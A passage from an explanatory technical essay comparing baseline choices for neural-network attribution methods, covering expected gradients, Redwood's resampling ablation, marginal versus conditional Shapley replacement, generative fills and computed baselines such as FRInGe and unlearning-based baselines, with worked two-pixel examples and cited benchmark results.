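The average output over the dataset is a reasonable guess at the output for an unseen picture. On a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, an accurate network gives "goldfinch" an average probability of about 0.001. The scores for a confidently recognised goldfinch therefore sum to nearly the whole output, as they do with a black baseline. If a network finds a disease in 30% of scans, the average is closer to 0.30, and the scores for an output of 0.95 sum to only about 0.65.

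If baselines are drawn from the dataset, the black beetle's pixels can receive nonzero scores, because they differ from the pixels in most other photographs. The difference xᵢ − x'ᵢ forces a pixel's score to zero only if the pixel matches the baseline in every draw. Drawing from the dataset also solves the problem of the checkered box that Kindermans and colleagues added to every digit. The box is in every training image, so it is in every baseline and cancels in the difference. With a single baseline, the user had to know to add the box to it.

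Drawing baselines from the dataset can help reveal a fault that a black baseline would miss. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a modified set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the answer, from 0 for the digit 0 up to 255 for the digit 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner showed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients marked the corner as important. A black baseline would have given the corner a score of exactly zero for a picture of a 0, because the corner is black in that picture.

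Erion and colleagues also compared methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of how well an attribution finds the features that matter to a model. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, mostly by around 2%. The measures are closely related and use the same data, so this is weaker evidence than 17 wins in 18 independent trials.

### Replacing activations inside a network

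Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to prefer real replacements while studying the internal parts of networks. Its researchers developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about how a network produces some behaviour. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they replace its activation (the numbers it outputs) with the activation it had on another input from the dataset. They call this resampling ablation. The common alternatives are zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over the dataset. These are roughly equivalent to using a black image and a dataset-mean image as baselines. The researchers give three arguments against zero and mean ablation.

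One reason to draw replacements from the dataset is that zero and the mean can push the network off-distribution in an arbitrary way. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its activations form a ring when plotted. Their mean lies in the middle of the ring, where there are no activations. Zero may be just as unlike the component's actual activations. Redwood's researchers say zero is slightly more reasonable for a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they add that it is rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally.

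They also argue that setting an irrelevant component to its mean can either worsen or improve measured performance. For example, a model that predicts a number might have a component that is irrelevant on the data in question. Setting this component to its mean might happen to raise every prediction by 1, which training had no reason to correct. If the truth is 10 and the model predicts 12, the error grows from 2 to 3, and the component looks useful. If the model predicts 8 instead, the error shrinks from 2 to 1, and the component looks harmful.

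The remaining argument is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. Redwood's example is a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but if dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose M1 supplies the size of the answer, and M2 and M3 each supply its sign, +1 or −1, with both signs equally common. The model takes the sign from M2, or from M3 if M2 is at zero.

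The average of M2 is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. Either one makes the model switch to M3, so the sign stays right and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling gives M2 the sign from another input. Because this value doesn't look missing, the model uses it instead of switching to M3 and gets the sign wrong half the time.

Redwood's researchers call the example somewhat unrealistic. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model can manage without M2, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model normally works. Similarly, a network trained on pictures with randomly blacked-out patches may respond to a black patch by relying on the rest of the picture, in which case a black baseline would hide its usual reliance on that patch.

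Activations taken from real inputs may still be inconsistent with one another. The irrelevant activations can all come from the same input or from several, and Redwood's researchers think these choices test subtly different hypotheses. They do not draw every activation separately, because they want the inputs to each part of the network to keep some of their usual correlations, though they are not sure which ones matter.

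### Two pixels with real replacements

The two-pixel example from the first section shows what changes when the replacements come from the data. The dataset contains (0,0) and (1,1) in equal numbers, and the explained input is (1,1). Marginal replacement draws one of the two images, without regard to the pixels that remain, and copies the missing pixels from it. If only the first pixel is kept, the value is

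v({1}) = ½ f(1,0) + ½ f(1,1)

and if neither is kept, it is ½ f(0,0) + ½ f(1,1), which equals ½ for all four models.

| Model | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v(N) | Shapley values (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | (½, 0) |
| x₂ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | (0, ½) |
| x₁·x₂ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | (¼, ¼) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | (¼, ¼) |

For the product, the first pixel adds nothing when it enters first and ½ when it enters second, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼. For the maximum, it adds ½ when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, so its score is also ¼.

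Each score is half what it was against a black baseline, because half the draws are the white image itself and contribute nothing. The scores sum to 1 − ½ = ½. Although the models agree on every image in the dataset, they still get three different explanations. The differences still come from (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur in the dataset. Drawing from the data only makes these hybrid inputs less frequent.

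The result also depends on drawing both missing pixels from the same image. If each were drawn separately, the four combinations of black and white would be equally likely when nothing was kept. Then v(∅) would be ¼ for the product and ¾ for the maximum, and the scores would be (⅜, ⅜) and (⅛, ⅛). Separate draws distinguish the two models only because they use (1,0) and (0,1) more often.

### Mixtures of real photographs

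The same problem arises with full-sized pictures. A Shapley calculation might keep the goldfinch's head and fill the rest of the frame with parts of a lorry. Expected gradients runs the network on a blend of the bird and the lorry, much like a double exposure. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions*, credit expected gradients with successfully addressing concerns about off-distribution baselines. But as Sturmfels and colleagues note, the blended images don't belong to the training distribution either. Blending in a lorry also adds new shapes to the photograph, which a fade from black does not.

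A photograph drawn from the dataset may also contain the class being explained. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, this happens about once in 1,000 draws and hardly matters. But if 40% of the scans in a medical dataset show a tumour, 40% of the baselines for a tumour scan will show one as well. The model's output barely differs between two tumour scans, so these draws add almost nothing to the total attribution. They still shift credit from the pixels where the baseline shows a tumour to the pixels where the patient's scan shows one.

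Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background. They support this with example maps but don't directly measure how much credit the background receives. A plausible mechanism is that background pixels can receive credit for whatever the drawn photograph shows in the same place, as with the dog baseline in the previous section. Averaging over many photographs spreads out this misplaced credit but doesn't guarantee that it cancels.

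There is also a more general argument against baselines far from the explained input. Consider a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when neither feature exceeds 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both do. At (1.5, 1.5) and at (4, 4), a small change in the first feature has three times the effect of the same change in the second. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The second feature scores higher at (1.5, 1.5) because two-thirds of the path from the baseline lies in the region where that feature has the larger effect. With a baseline in the same region as the input and equally far from it in both features, the scores are in the ratio 3 to 1 for both inputs.

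To find nearby baselines for photographs, Yang and colleagues sort the training images into groups with similar network outputs and draw only from the group to which the explained image belongs. They tested the method on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, with all 50,000 validation images. In the insertion test, which restores pixels in order of attributed importance and rewards a fast recovery of the output, the scores were:

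| Baselines | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Black image (integrated gradients) | 0.425 | 0.489 |
| Whole training set (expected gradients) | 0.443 | 0.526 |
| Group with similar outputs | 0.487 | 0.547 |

The deletion test removes pixels and rewards a fast fall in the model's output. On this test, local baselines were barely better than baselines drawn from the whole training set, at 0.175 against 0.180 for VGG-16 and 0.257 against 0.259 for ResNet-34 (lower is better). Each method had only 20 gradient calls per image, and expected gradients, which samples the whole training set, improved when it had more, so part of its deficit was sampling noise.

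The groups were also broad. Yang and colleagues used nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, so each group held on average the equivalent of more than a hundred classes. With much narrower groups, a goldfinch might have been compared mostly with other goldfinches. The map would then show how this goldfinch differs from the others, and little of what makes the network recognise a goldfinch.

### Choosing the comparison

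The right photographs to draw from depend on what the user wants to know, which is the best reply to the objection that a drawn image may contain the wrong thing. Someone who asks why the network chose "goldfinch" and not "house finch" should draw baselines from photographs of house finches. Both birds often appear among leaves, so leaves should get little credit on average, and the yellow plumage should get more. If the baselines were photographs of lorries, the beak and the leaves could both get credit, because such photographs rarely contain either.

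*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) develops this view and gives the example of a rejected credit application. To explain why a model rejected it, one should compare it with accepted applications. To explain why a newborn girl's predicted adult height differs from the benchmark for girls, one should compare her only with other girls. The particle physicists in the previous section similarly compared signal events with background events.

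When the user has no alternative in mind, Hentschel proposes comparing the prediction with a neutral one, the best single guess without any information about the case. For a model that predicts a number, this is the average outcome. He gives the most weight to real inputs for which the model's prediction is close to neutral, whereas expected gradients weights all inputs equally, including those with extreme predictions.

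His test function, f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, shows how much this can change. The two features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, so each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is only 1. Take the input (−1, 0), for which f is 4. His formulas and averages give these scores:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
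|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All inputs (expected gradients) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inputs with a neutral prediction | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

The average input gives a different total because a curved function's average output is not its output at the average input. This is also a reason to prefer many real images to one dataset-mean image. The other two baselines give the same total but divide it differently among the features. Inputs with a neutral prediction have an average x₂ of 0.44, so an x₂ of 0 is low compared with them, although it is average for the whole dataset.

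Because neutral inputs are more alike, their scores also vary less from draw to draw. In this example, expected gradients needs nearly four times as many draws for the same precision. Hentschel also tested a classifier of handwritten digits. The comparison sets of real images gave largely similar results in aggregate, though not on every prediction, while a black baseline gave sharply different results. If this holds more widely, using real images instead of a blank one matters more than which real images are used.

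However, this is a self-published working paper, and its argument doesn't justify calling the neutral question "canonical". A user who wants to know why the model rejected an application has no special reason to start from the average applicant. The method is also harder to apply with many classes, because an input counts as neutral only if its probabilities for all the classes are close to their average. A network with 1,000 classes is usually confident about a photograph, so few real photographs would qualify.

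Other recent proposals also let the user choose what to compare with. Payne and colleagues average gradients over any set of inputs, for example those within a chosen distance of the photograph. Their maps changed noticeably with the distance. Their formula leaves out the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so the scores no longer add up to a difference in output. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) specifies the comparison as a set of class probabilities instead of a set of images. Martino and Tschiatschek normally make all classes equally likely, but note that one could favour a particular alternative class or give two classes equal probability.

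In the two-pixel example, asking why the output is 1 and not 0 restricts the baselines to images with an output of 0. The only such image is (0,0), so this contrastive question leads to the black baseline and the same scores as before. The scores again sum to the full output of 1, and no drawn baseline has the output being explained. But every calculation that keeps one pixel and replaces the other now runs the model on (1,0) or (0,1), because the replacement doesn't depend on the pixel that is kept.

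## The case for filling in from the pixels that remain

In the two-pixel dataset, a single white pixel is enough to tell that the other is white. Conditional replacement makes use of this by drawing the missing pixels only from images that match the explained input on the kept ones. The value of a kept set becomes

v(S) = E[ f(x') | x' matches x on S ]

where x' is a complete image from the data distribution. Every image that the network receives is then one the data could have produced. As with marginal replacement, v(N) is f(x) and v(∅) is the average output over the data, so the scores have the same total. Only its division among the pixels changes.

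### Why a hybrid should look real

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show how unrealistic hybrids can distort attributions. A network gave the correct class a probability of 0.832 for a photograph of a freight car. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey patch covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey patches covered pieces of the background and left the car in view. A map based on these numbers would rank the background far above the car. The network may well use the scenery, but the drops were smaller when an inpainting program filled the same gaps with plausible content, so much of the effect seems to come from the grey shapes.

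A single photograph can't show how often this happens, and nobody knows the correct explanation for it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses an artificial dataset with known explanations. Each of its 10,000 points is a list of 20 numbers. In 99% of them, all 20 numbers are noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The rest are outliers, in which the first five numbers lie near the opposite value. A detector learned to spot the outliers with 100% accuracy, and the correct explanation for each is that its first five numbers disagree with the other fifteen.

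Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five numbers did not get the five largest Shapley values. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement does worse because it can mix two ordinary points, one with its numbers near 1 and the other with its numbers near 0, into a point whose numbers disagree. The detector correctly classifies this mixture as an outlier, but the explanation then depends on outliers that the replacement created.

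They found a related problem with handwritten digits. On marginal hybrids, their network could make sensible predictions only when nearly all the pixels came from the original digit, so the scores depended mainly on very large sets of kept pixels. With conditional replacement, far fewer original pixels were enough.

### Generating the missing pixels

When the input has only a few yes-or-no features, one can search the data for examples that match the kept values. This doesn't work for photographs, because almost no other photograph will match even a small patch exactly. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) instead approximates the conditional average with generative models, which are networks trained to produce images like those in a dataset.

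One of their models was a variational autoencoder, which compresses the incomplete picture into a short code and decodes a complete picture from that code. Another was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network fills the holes while a second learns to tell filled pictures from real ones. They also tried filling each missing pixel with the average of the remaining pixels in a 15 × 15 window around it. They compared these methods with three simple fills: the dataset's mean colour, a blurred copy of the picture and random colours.

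In practice, this only approximates the formula. For the autoencoder, Chang and colleagues used the average predicted picture because it worked better than random draws. But the output for an average picture generally differs from the average output over many pictures.

In a test on 1,000 photographs, they removed pixels at random and filled the gaps. The classifier gave the correct class a higher probability with the autoencoder and the GAN than with any other fill. They then made saliency maps for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each map, they searched for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the fill replaces all the others. The table gives two measures of these maps, and lower is better for both.

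| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blurred copy | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the marked pixels does not match the box that people drew around the object. To compute the saliency metric, researchers crop the photograph to the marked pixels, enlarge the crop and run the classifier on it. The metric is the logarithm of the crop's share of the photograph minus the logarithm of the class probability, so a small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a low score, which is better.

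The GAN was the best fill on the saliency metric and the worst on localisation. Chang and colleagues put this down to its maps marking only the few pixels that the classifier needs, while the human boxes enclose whole objects. That is plausible, and localisation is a weak test anyway, because a box over the middle half of every photograph had an error of 46.9%, lower than five of the six fills. On the saliency metric, where lower is better, the same box scored 0.414, and of the six fills only the GAN did better. However, an earlier method with simple fills, from Dabkowski and Gal, scored 0.076, so a good result on this metric doesn't require a generative model.

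Chang and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to bring the class score down. The GAN's maps required removing the fewest pixels, but the GAN also supplied the replacements, which they note may have favoured its maps. However, the maps from the autoencoder and the local average also beat those from the simple fills.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested more directly whether a fill removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran a classifier to identify the species. It was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey shape, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Noise was therefore the most thorough fill, and inpainting's advantage over it is realism. Guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the surroundings, perhaps together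 with the bird's outline, must still hold clues to the species after inpainting or noise.

The same inpainting program did badly when Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and asked for a new background. It pasted in stray feathers and beaks, because it had learned to fill holes in scenes rather than invent scenes around objects. This is a problem for the maps in the table, since Chang and colleagues used the same program and kept only a small region of each photograph. Shapley values have the same problem. In a random order, a pixel is as likely to enter when a tenth of the picture is present as when nine-tenths are, so many fills have to invent most of a photograph.

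Chang and colleagues accept that their method can only be as good as its generative model, and expect it to improve as such models do. Frye and colleagues avoid generating images by training a second network that takes only the kept pixels and predicts the first network's output on the complete image. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is exactly the conditional average v(S). On handwritten digits, the average squared error was 0.0121 for this network, 0.0257 for a generative model and 0.0448 for marginal replacement. These errors measure how closely each approach approximates the conditional average, not whether the conditional average is the right thing to compute.

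Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use a different standard. They break a network's output down into patterns, which are groups of pixels that contribute only when all are present. A bird's forehead, eyes and beak might form a "head" pattern. Removing the forehead should cancel this pattern without creating a new one. Blurring the forehead may leave part of the pattern's effect in place, and a row of black patches may create a new pattern by looking like a line.

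A smaller ratio of leftover and newly created effects is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, conditional replacement scored 0.40, compared with 0.66 for black, 0.73 for blur and 0.80 for the mean colour. On handwritten digits it scored 0.38, which was better than blur at 0.42 and black at 1.17 but worse than the mean at 0.30. Realistic fills usually did better, but they still left some of the old effects or added new ones.

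### Snow replaced by snow

The main objection is that a fill based on the kept pixels can put back the information it was meant to remove. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Back to the Baseline* with a well-known example in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a generative model replaces part of the snow, it paints more snow to match the rest of the scene. If it replaces the dog, it paints snow there as well, which adds to the evidence the classifier relies on. They conclude that this kind of fill is suitable only if the classifier ignores the background, but whether it does is one of the things a saliency map is supposed to show.

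This objection affects how to interpret the results above. Chang and colleagues treated a high class probability after random removal as a sign of a good fill because they assumed that scattered gaps should not destroy the evidence for a class. But a fill can also keep the probability high by restoring what was in the gaps. For the handwritten digits whose top left corner encodes the answer, a good generative model could infer the corner's brightness from the rest of a 7 and restore it. Removing the corner would then leave the network's output unchanged, even though the network relies heavily on that corner.

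Better generative models make this worse. Picard and colleagues tried a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. They used it to fill the gaps left by two attribution methods, one that had selected scattered pixels for removal and one that had selected a more orderly set. The two filled pictures were almost the same, so both methods would get similar scores on the deletion test. The output depended more on what the diffusion model could reconstruct than on which pixels had been removed. Picard and colleagues do not yet trust such fills for judging attribution methods, though they leave open that better ones may come.

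Shapley values are partly protected, because they also include cases where only a few patches are kept. Suppose no patches are kept at first, and the first one added shows snow. The fills for the rest of the image will then show more snow, so the output rises and that patch gets the credit. Averaged over all orders, the snow gets a share of the credit, but so does anything else that suggests snow. If most huskies in the dataset stand in snow, the husky's fur will get credit even if the classifier never uses it.

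### One explanation for four models

The two-pixel example shows this exactly. The explained input is (1,1), and the only image in the dataset with a white first pixel is (1,1) itself. If we keep the first pixel, conditional replacement must therefore make the second one white, and the same holds the other way round:

v({1}) = v({2}) = v(N) = f(1,1) = 1

If we keep neither, the average output is v(∅) = ½, as before. The first pixel's Shapley value is

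φ₁ = ½ ( 1 − ½ ) + ½ ( 1 − 1 ) = ¼

and the second pixel's is the same. Nothing in this calculation depends on which of the four models we use, so x₁, x₂, x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, x₂) all get (¼, ¼). The outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), which caused all the earlier differences, never enter the calculation.

The four models agree on all the data, and now they also have the same explanation. But for the model x₁, half of the credit goes to a pixel that the model does not use. Removing one pixel at a time would be even less informative, because the fill would restore the missing white pixel, the output would stay at 1, and both pixels would score zero for every model.

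### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this same example, with the model x₁, as evidence against conditional replacement. They trace the error to confusing observing a value with setting it. A falling barometer signals a likely storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Similarly, observing that one pixel is white gives information about the other, but setting it to white does not change the other.

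The argument distinguishes the features of the real object from the numbers fed into the program. The real features may influence one another in complicated ways that we may not know. The program is simpler, because its inputs cause its output and we can set any input without changing the others. If we set the kept inputs to their values in x, the other inputs keep their original joint distribution. This is marginal replacement, with all the missing pixels drawn together from one image.

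A feature that the model ignores then always scores zero. Conditional replacement can give such a feature a nonzero score, even though Shapley's conditions seem to rule this out. The relevant condition applies only to features that never change v. Under conditional replacement, the second pixel does change v for the model x₁, because keeping it reveals what the first pixel must be.

Lundberg and Lee defined the values in their widely used SHAP package with conditional averages, then approximated them with marginal averages by assuming, for simplicity, that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal averages were the right quantity, and that later attempts to get closer to the conditional ones made the results worse.

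They support this with experiments on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. One experiment used measurements from smartphone sensors. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared the two kinds of Shapley value with the true contributions. The marginal values were much closer. However, the marginal Shapley value for a linear model also equals the coefficient times the distance from the average, so their definition of the true contribution already assumes that the marginal values are correct. The experiments therefore don't support the causal argument.

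### Models that agree on every real input

Frye and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that a model's formula alone can mislead us about what the model depends on. In the two-pixel data, x₁ − x₂ is always zero, so we could add any multiple of it to a model without changing any prediction. Features in real data also constrain one another, so for any model, many formulas make the same predictions on the data. Marginal replacement gives these formulas different explanations.

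They show why this matters with census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when the entry for sex was switched. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks.

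The zero is correct in a strict sense, since the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex. But its predictions about men and women hardly changed, presumably because other entries gave it the same information. The zero would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the network treats men and women differently.

A developer can also exploit this. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Frye and colleagues, showed that a model can behave differently on real data and on the hybrid inputs that explanation methods create. The explanation then describes harmless behaviour that real people never encounter. Conditional replacement closes this loophole if its fills are perfect, because the model then receives only realistic inputs. If the generative model is imperfect, some of the loophole remains, because the model being explained could learn to recognise the fills.

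The strongest objection to conditional replacement is that it can describe the data and little else. If a model's predictions match the true probabilities, v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the kept features, whatever the model does internally. Frye and colleagues present this as an advantage and confirm it on a survey of drug use, where a model predicted whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of these answers and measured how much each answer improved accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. But the same property is a drawback for someone who wants to find a fault inside one particular network, because every equally accurate network gets the same scores.

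### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two kinds of replacement should depend on the explanation's purpose. In their first case, a bank turns down a loan application. The applicant wants to know what to change, and only changes to features the bank's model uses can affect the decision, so the explanation should be true to the model.

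They tested this with records from an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set the top ones, up to ten, to their averages, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is close to inevitable, since for a linear model the marginal ranking picks the features that change the prediction most when reset. The test also assumes an applicant can change one feature while everything related to it stays the same, which may be impossible in practice.

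In their second case, a biologist wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. The model is only a tool for this, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because a gene left out of the model could still get credit if it was correlated with one the model used.

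They also found that a different type of linear model, which spreads its weights over similar genes, did about as well with marginal replacement. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. If the model is only a tool, researchers can change the model instead of the method of explanation.

Another of their examples shows that the same behaviour can be useful or misleading. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it correlates with the inputs. This would mislead someone who took the score to mean that the model uses body mass index. But if a company had deliberately left out a feature such as sex, a high score for it would be a warning that other features might be acting as proxies.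 Chen and colleagues add that a simple check of the correlations could give the same warning.

For most uses of explanation methods, they favor being true to the model. But all their examples are linear models, which respond to a change in one feature in the same way everywhere, including on unrealistic hybrids. These examples therefore leave out the main difficulty with image networks, which is that a network's response to a goldfinch's head among pieces of a lorry may be largely unrelated to its response to a goldfinch.

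*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests marginal values for sparse models and conditional values for those with highly correlated inputs. This advice doesn't cover a sparse model with correlated inputs, such as the leukaemia gene model.

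*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a middle way, which is to fill in the other features with values they could take if someone set the kept ones in the real world. Suppose the two features in our example are facts about a person instead of pixels, and the first causes the second. Setting the first to 1 then makes the second 1 as well, but setting the second leaves the first as likely to be 0 as 1. The attributions for the model x₂ are (¼, ¼), because the first feature affects the output through the second. For the model x₁ they are (½, 0), because the second feature doesn't affect the output.

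The causal approach requires knowing which features cause which, and this is often unknown. For photographs, the causal structure is at least fairly clear. Neighbouring pixels are alike because they show the same object in the same light, not because they cause one another. When features are related only through a common cause, causal Shapley values are the same as marginal ones. So for pixels the causal approach amounts to marginal replacement, and the network is again given hybrid images unlike those it was trained on.

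## The case for fitting the baseline to the model, or the model to the baseline

Hybrid images cause problems because training never determined how the network should respond to them. More realistic fills can help, but they require a generative model that users can trust. Without one, a developer can use the network to compute a baseline that it treats as empty, or train the network to treat a chosen blank as missing.

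### Blank to a person but not to a network

When people see a grey rectangle over part of a photograph, they assume it is hiding something. Picard and colleagues argue that a network has learned no such convention, and that its response to a grey patch depends on its architecture and training images. They gave complete baseline images to ResNet50V2, a network trained on ImageNet. If the images had contained no evidence for any class, the scores would have been nearly equal, but for most baselines the network confidently predicted particular classes.

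If the method is explaining one of those classes, the scores account for only part of the prediction. Checking the output at the baseline, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, would reveal the problem but wouldn't supply a better baseline. Several newer methods compute one from the network.

### Equal probabilities for every class

The most direct approach is to look for an image that gives the network no preference between classes. Tan (2023) proposed this in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

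H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. With C classes, the entropy is highest when every class has probability 1/C.

Many images can produce these equal probabilities, so a method also needs a way to choose among them. In FRInGe, Martino and Tschiatschek start from the photograph being explained and change it in small steps until the probabilities are as close to equal as the method can make them.

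Martino and Tschiatschek plan the sequence of predictions before changing the image. The class probabilities sum to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The method follows the shortest arc on this sphere from the network's predictions for the photograph to equal probabilities for all classes, then squares the coordinates to turn them back into probabilities. If a two-class network initially gives one class a probability of 1, the probabilities halfway along the arc are about 0.85 and 0.15, whereas a straight line would give 0.75 and 0.25. They prefer this geometry because, apart from its scale, it is the only one that stays the same under transformations that lose no statistical information.

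At each step, the method changes the image to reduce

1 − Σ √( p_c(x) × q_c )

where q_c is the next planned probability for class c. This quantity is zero when the predictions match the plan. The method also limits the size of each step and favours smooth changes to the image. To get the attribution, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's change at every step, then adds up the results.

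Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. The table shows some of the results for one network, ResNet-18. Magnitude-aligned insertion is a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the share of the attribution restored so far matches the recovery in the network's confidence. Higher is better for both insertion tests, and lower is better for deletion.

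| Method | Insertion | Magnitude-aligned insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.415 | 0.443 | 0.178 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.096 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.597 | 0.130 |
| FRInGe without smoothing | 0.347 | 0.399 | 0.207 |
| Plain gradient steps without smoothing | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.195 |

FRInGe beat all ten methods on magnitude-aligned insertion for five of the six networks. Blur Integrated Gradients did best on ordinary insertion and deletion, but these tests used blurred images as the fill, which may have favoured it.

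The versions in the last two rows target equal predictions, yet they did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on all three tests, which weakens the argument for equal predictions. FRInGe's advantage on this network therefore depends on smoothing, which is an assumption about images, not a property of the network. A variant that needs less compute targets only a probability of 1/C for the explained class and ignores how the rest is shared among the other classes. It beat the full method on ordinary insertion and deletion for five of the six networks, so making all 1,000 classes equally likely may not be necessary.

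FRInGe often stops short of its target. For ResNet-50, even without the limit on how far the image can move at each step, the final predictions were on average only about as spread out as equal probabilities over 90 of the 1,000 classes. The limit tended to leave the predictions further from equal, and with it the scores missed their proper total by an average of 42%. FRInGe also took 44 to 319 seconds per photograph, depending on the network, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 blends.

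Even if the predictions were exactly equal, the image might still contain evidence. A picture with equally strong signs of a cat and a dog could give each class a probability of ½, just like an empty picture. It is also questionable to treat equal probabilities as neutral when some classes are more common than others. For a disease found in 30% of scans, a doctor with no information about a patient would estimate a probability of 0.30, not 0.50. Martino and Tschiatschek allow other targets for such cases.

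### An image with no features

Picard and colleagues avoid the problem of balanced evidence by looking one layer further back. The last layer of a classifier usually computes the class scores from a list of features z:

scores = W z + b

The weights W determine how much each feature counts for each class, and the biases b are constants. If every feature is zero, only the biases remain. An input with signs of a cat and a dog, as in the earlier example, would not make every feature zero unless the network's features don't respond to those signs.

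The method searches for an image x' that minimises ‖z(x')‖², the sum of the squared features. To keep the result from being arbitrary noise, it treats the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones for gradual shading to narrow ones for fine detail. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average over the dataset and changes only the waves' positions. The result has a typical mix of coarse and fine patterns, but it doesn't have to look like a photograph.

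The same procedure gave very different images for nine ImageNet networks. Picard and colleagues found that a network's architecture, training data and data augmentation (the altered copies of images used in training) all substantially affected the result. They conclude that no single image can be empty for every network. Giving each network its own baseline makes maps from different networks harder to compare, because a difference between the maps may come from the baselines.

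In their tests, this baseline balanced removing evidence against staying close to the data better than the usual fills did. However, they measured the remaining evidence by the class scores, which are low almost by construction for an image whose features are all zero. They measured closeness to the data by the distance to the nearest training image in the same network's feature space. From a vector of zeros, that distance is the length of the nearest training image's feature vector, which may not be small, so an image without features can still be unusual for the network.

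The search is also not guaranteed to find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect result would be empty only as a complete image. Pasting part of it next to a goldfinch's head creates edges that the search did not account for. The other computed baselines have the same problem when they supply parts of a hybrid image, because their objectives apply to complete inputs.

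### A baseline from unlearning

A baseline could instead remove only what the network uses to recognise one particular photograph. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, call their version of this idea UNI. It briefly makes the network worse at recognising the photograph and uses the result to find a baseline for the original network:

1. Copy the network and change the copy's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the photograph.
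2. Run the photograph through the copy and record its predictions.
3. Search for a slightly altered photograph that gives nearly the same predictions in the original network.
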